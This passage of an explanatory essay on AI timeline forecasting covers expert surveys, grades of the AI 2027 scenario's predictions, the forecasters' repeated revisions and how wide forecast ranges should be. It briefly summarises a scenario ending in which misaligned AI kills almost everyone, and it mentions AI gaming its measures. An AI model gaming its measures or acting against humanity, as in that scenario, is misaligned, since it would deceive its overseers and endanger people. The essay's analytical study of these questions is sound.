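All four predict that AI will do a growing share of the work and people will get more done, which is what companies were reporting in 2026. The workshop participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. But they doubted that evidence could settle in advance whether one was coming, because each side could explain away results that seemed to favour the other.

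### How the two sides read the same facts

According to Patel, for example, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The ratio of Claude-led work to the rest therefore grew at least 35-fold in six months, from at most 1:99 to 26:74. If the share follows an ordinary S-shaped curve, with this ratio growing at the same rate, Claude will lead 99% of the work around June 2027.

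A sceptic would answer that AI takes over the easiest tasks first, so its share might level off at 60%. The next few measurements should help settle this, because growth would soon slow if 60% were the limit.

Later evidence sometimes favours one side. In 2025 models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Workshop participants who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the harness, the software that connected the models to the computer. In a similar case later, changes to the harness multiplied scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without any change to the models. This supports the harness explanation, at least for tasks with quick feedback.

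The most important dispute is whether AI that is good at tasks with checkable answers will also be good at choosing research directions. Fifteen of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is validation, because AI can generate plenty of ideas but has trouble recognising the good ones. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

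Cindy Wu made a related objection in response to Patel's essay. Before AI can raise a score, someone has to define a score worth raising, and Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. In his follow-up, Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that real improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at writing text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs, then became useful in many other fields.

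Patel's reply works well for training methods, which laboratories can compare on several measures. It doesn't fully answer Wu, because people devised all the measures Patel lists and each of them misses something. Companies also need new measures as models outgrow the old ones, and METR's trial suggests that AI is still poor at designing them. If AI still can't design good measures by the time it can do nearly everything else, people will still have to do an important part of AI research.

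The two sides also disagree about how far skill at AI research extends to other work. Some of the workshop's participants thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected companies to need large amounts of new data from each industry, which is much harder for them to collect than data about their own research. Which group is right depends partly on how much data AI systems need to learn a task (their sample efficiency), and partly on whether a field can replace slow real-world trials with simulation. If the second group is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and most other work could still not be automated until 2040.

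Forecasters can also interpret missing evidence in two ways. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, having ideas and, at the top, setting strategy. They warn that there may be little sign of AI reaching the top rung until shortly before full automation. The fact that no AI system can yet set a laboratory's direction is therefore weaker evidence for a long wait than it seems, although it is not evidence for a short one. It would be more informative to know how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. It would also help to know how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI compared with those designed mainly by people, since computing power is expensive and the comparison would show how far managers trust AI's research taste.

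## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Other early researchers were more cautious. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

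A list of failed predictions makes forecasters look more biased toward early dates than they are. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do everything people can, so every predicted date that has passed was too early. The list leaves out predictions that are too late, because nobody can show that they're wrong until such a machine exists.

Some forecasters based their predictions on the computing power of the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system, had a median of 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this method with a surprisingly good record. That is premature, because the late 2020s aren't over and a few of the many old forecasts will look good by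 luck.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect machines to reach two milestones. The first is being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. The second is being able to take over every occupation by the same standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey. The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each milestone.

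| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for every occupation first moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier.

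The 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 survey is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% typically named one 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts.

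Analysts' choices also add some uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

A separate 2019 survey questioned 49 of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could have shifted that much by chance. New respondents gave 2060. So researchers as a group were not steadily shortening their forecasts before 2023.

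Forecasters did much better on nearer and narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve milestones from the 2016 survey and found that respondents had placed six too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range, because AI had still not reached it. A well-calibrated group should expect about one such miss in twelve.

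The newest round, from December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Forecasters who answered later did only somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

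### What *AI 2027* predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with dated, numerical predictions, so it is unusually easy to grade. In the scenario, unreliable AI agents appear in mid-2025, and by early 2026 the leading company makes software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. AI nearly automates coding in early 2027. China then steals the company's model, and within about a year AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence. In one of the two endings, the companies keep racing and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and people survive.

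In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the group kept the date, partly because rewriting the story around a later year would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was therefore already a little faster than its lead author expected when it was published.

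In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the first predictions of the AI 2027 scenario. For each measure, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If something took 16 months to happen instead of 12, its pace was 75%. In February 2026 they put overall progress on the numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. With more data, they raised the figure to 75% in July. By August their estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them.

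| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

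The grade for time horizon depends a lot on the baseline. Real progress was 66% as fast as on the graph that the group first published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

In August the group said its biggest error was overestimating how much AI would matter to the public in its scenario. It had also expected China to merge its AI projects and concentrate its computing power by mid-2026, but saw no sign that this had happened. The leading American companies were also less secure than predicted. The group had been roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind.

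The grade for uplift mattered most for automated research, and it was poor. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the overall figure to 65%. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was about the same as the scenario's starting level.

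By November, that grade had reversed. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by more than the scenario had shown for that date, which put reality about five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this reversal may reflect real acceleration in 2026. But nobody had measured the speedup directly at either date, so the February grade compared the scenario's guess with a guess about the actual speedup.

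### Three years later, then three years earlier

The same group's forecasts moved a long way in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI: about 2027 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an Automated Coder: 2030 (Lifland's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar change for Lifland |
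| August 2026 | Automated Coder: spring 2028; Superhuman AI Researcher: even odds before 2029 (both Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The forecast lengthened by three to five years in December 2025, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. New evidence contributed little to the change.

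Less than a year later, METR's findings suggested that this early speed-up was much larger than in the new model. The group had improved its model in many ways but had apparently changed the most important quantity in the wrong direction. In December, Lifland was glad to have relied on a personal estimate that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, rather than on the old model's date of late 2028. By the following November, even late 2028 looked too late.

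In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier because new models had done better than they expected. In August they changed the dates only slightly. They felt more confident because three extrapolation methods agreed, but they lost that confidence in less than three months.

### Explaining the 4% surprise

Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave November's 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so how strongly does this one suggest that the model was wrong? Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, and thought that if it was badly wrong, such a speed-up had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, the probability that the model is wrong is

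(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04),

or about 53%. One surprise of this size should turn strong confidence into roughly even odds.

In a preliminary analysis, Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and a different structure for the model. One candidate they list is coding by systems close to being an Automated Coder. The speed-up also surprised Davidson, who suggests that AI may be more helpful with coding, or better at the rest of research, than he expected.

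Brendan Halstead had pointed to another possible cause in the August update, before the surprise. He noted that the model's input data did not properly account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could make progress unusually fast in 2026. The group had not updated those data since December. If a backlog explains much of the acceleration, the model underestimated a temporary burst, and its longer-run forecast may be less wrong than it looks.

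The 1.7 figure could also be too high. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of the increase would give a speed-up of only 1.24, which would have been much less surprising in August.

### Errors in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled having seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. In 2026, he underestimated how well AI would do on programming tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research reports that he had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

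Ajeya Cotra's error became clear even sooner. In mid-January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. Going from 24 to 100 hours takes about two doublings, or nearly nine months at the pace since 2023. Both numbers were estimates, though, because METR's test could not measure such long horizons.

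Company leaders have tended to predict advances too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, lists five prominent predictions settled by September and marks four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Even at Anthropic, Amodei's company, Claude was writing only 80% of the code in June 2026.

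Todd judges the companies less harshly than the Ledger does. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and a better guess was that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. The two verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, just like one that is decades off.

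Todd's own record is mixed. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He says forecasters made such errors because they didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so they guessed a pace between the old and the new. He says he also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

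Forecasters have also overestimated benchmark progress. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best score was 81%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Predicting benchmark scores correctly would not have been enough to predict how much AI changed ordinary work.

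Two sceptical forecasts remain unsettled. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expected automated research to take much longer to produce a takeoff than in the scenario. One reason was that Anthropic, the company apparently most focused on speeding up its own research, was also the most likely to slow down for safety. Anthropic has since postponed a training run for six weeks, which fits that expectation but is far too short a delay to support a much later date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research argued that the company's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would probably prove wrong. Little time remains for that forecast to come true, and in November Anthropic's best public model still fell short of human professionals on most freelance projects.

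### Good updating or overreaction?

Revising a forecast often can be reasonable. A forecaster who learned of METR's findings and changed nothing would need a good reason. But forecasters who can predict which way they will revise next should make that change now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to news, while repeated reversals suggest overreaction.

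Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin give a way to measure this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Suppose a forecaster first gives an event probability *p* and keeps revising until the outcome is known. If the revisions are rational, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

If a forecaster updates rationally, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 30% should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the outcome is known. Someone who goes from 30% to 10%, then 20%, then 60% has already reached 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.21, before the final and perhaps largest change to 0% or 100%. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the AI Futures Project's move from short timelines to long ones and back. One such path could be bad luck, so testing whether forecasters change their minds too much would require many forecasts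 by the same people.

The three revisions since December 2025 all moved the dates earlier, which looks more like forecasters reacting slowly than overreacting. The reversal before them came from rebuilding a model, so it reflects unsettled methods rather than excitement over news.

Tadepalli thinks forecasters do overreact, mostly to evidence for short timelines. His example of neglected evidence is Google DeepMind's return to the leading group with Gemini 4. DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He argues that a company with less AI help should not have caught up if such help were the main thing determining who leads. This argument is suggestive but weak, because DeepMind also has enormous computing resources and its rivals may be further ahead with models they haven't released. Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees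 many of the November revisions as overdue.

### How wide should the range be?

The size of past revisions gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty in a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about 1.4 years in April and 0.2 in August, and his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by at least a year in November. The root mean square of these revisions is about one year. If the next three are independent and similar in size, the median a year from now will have a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 years, and an 80% range of about 2.2 years on either side. For a milestone that someone now expects in late 2027, the range should therefore extend to at least early 2030. The real range should be wider, because this calculation covers only changes in the forecast over one year, and the forecast may still be wrong after those changes.

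Disagreement between experts widens the range further. Across all the questions Murphy and colleagues asked, about half the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. If that split applies to variance, a reader who doesn't know which expert to trust needs a range about 40% wider than a typical expert's own (a factor of √2).

A forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still assign them the wrong probabilities. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with only a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027. Eleven months later, Lifland thought a harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of that year.
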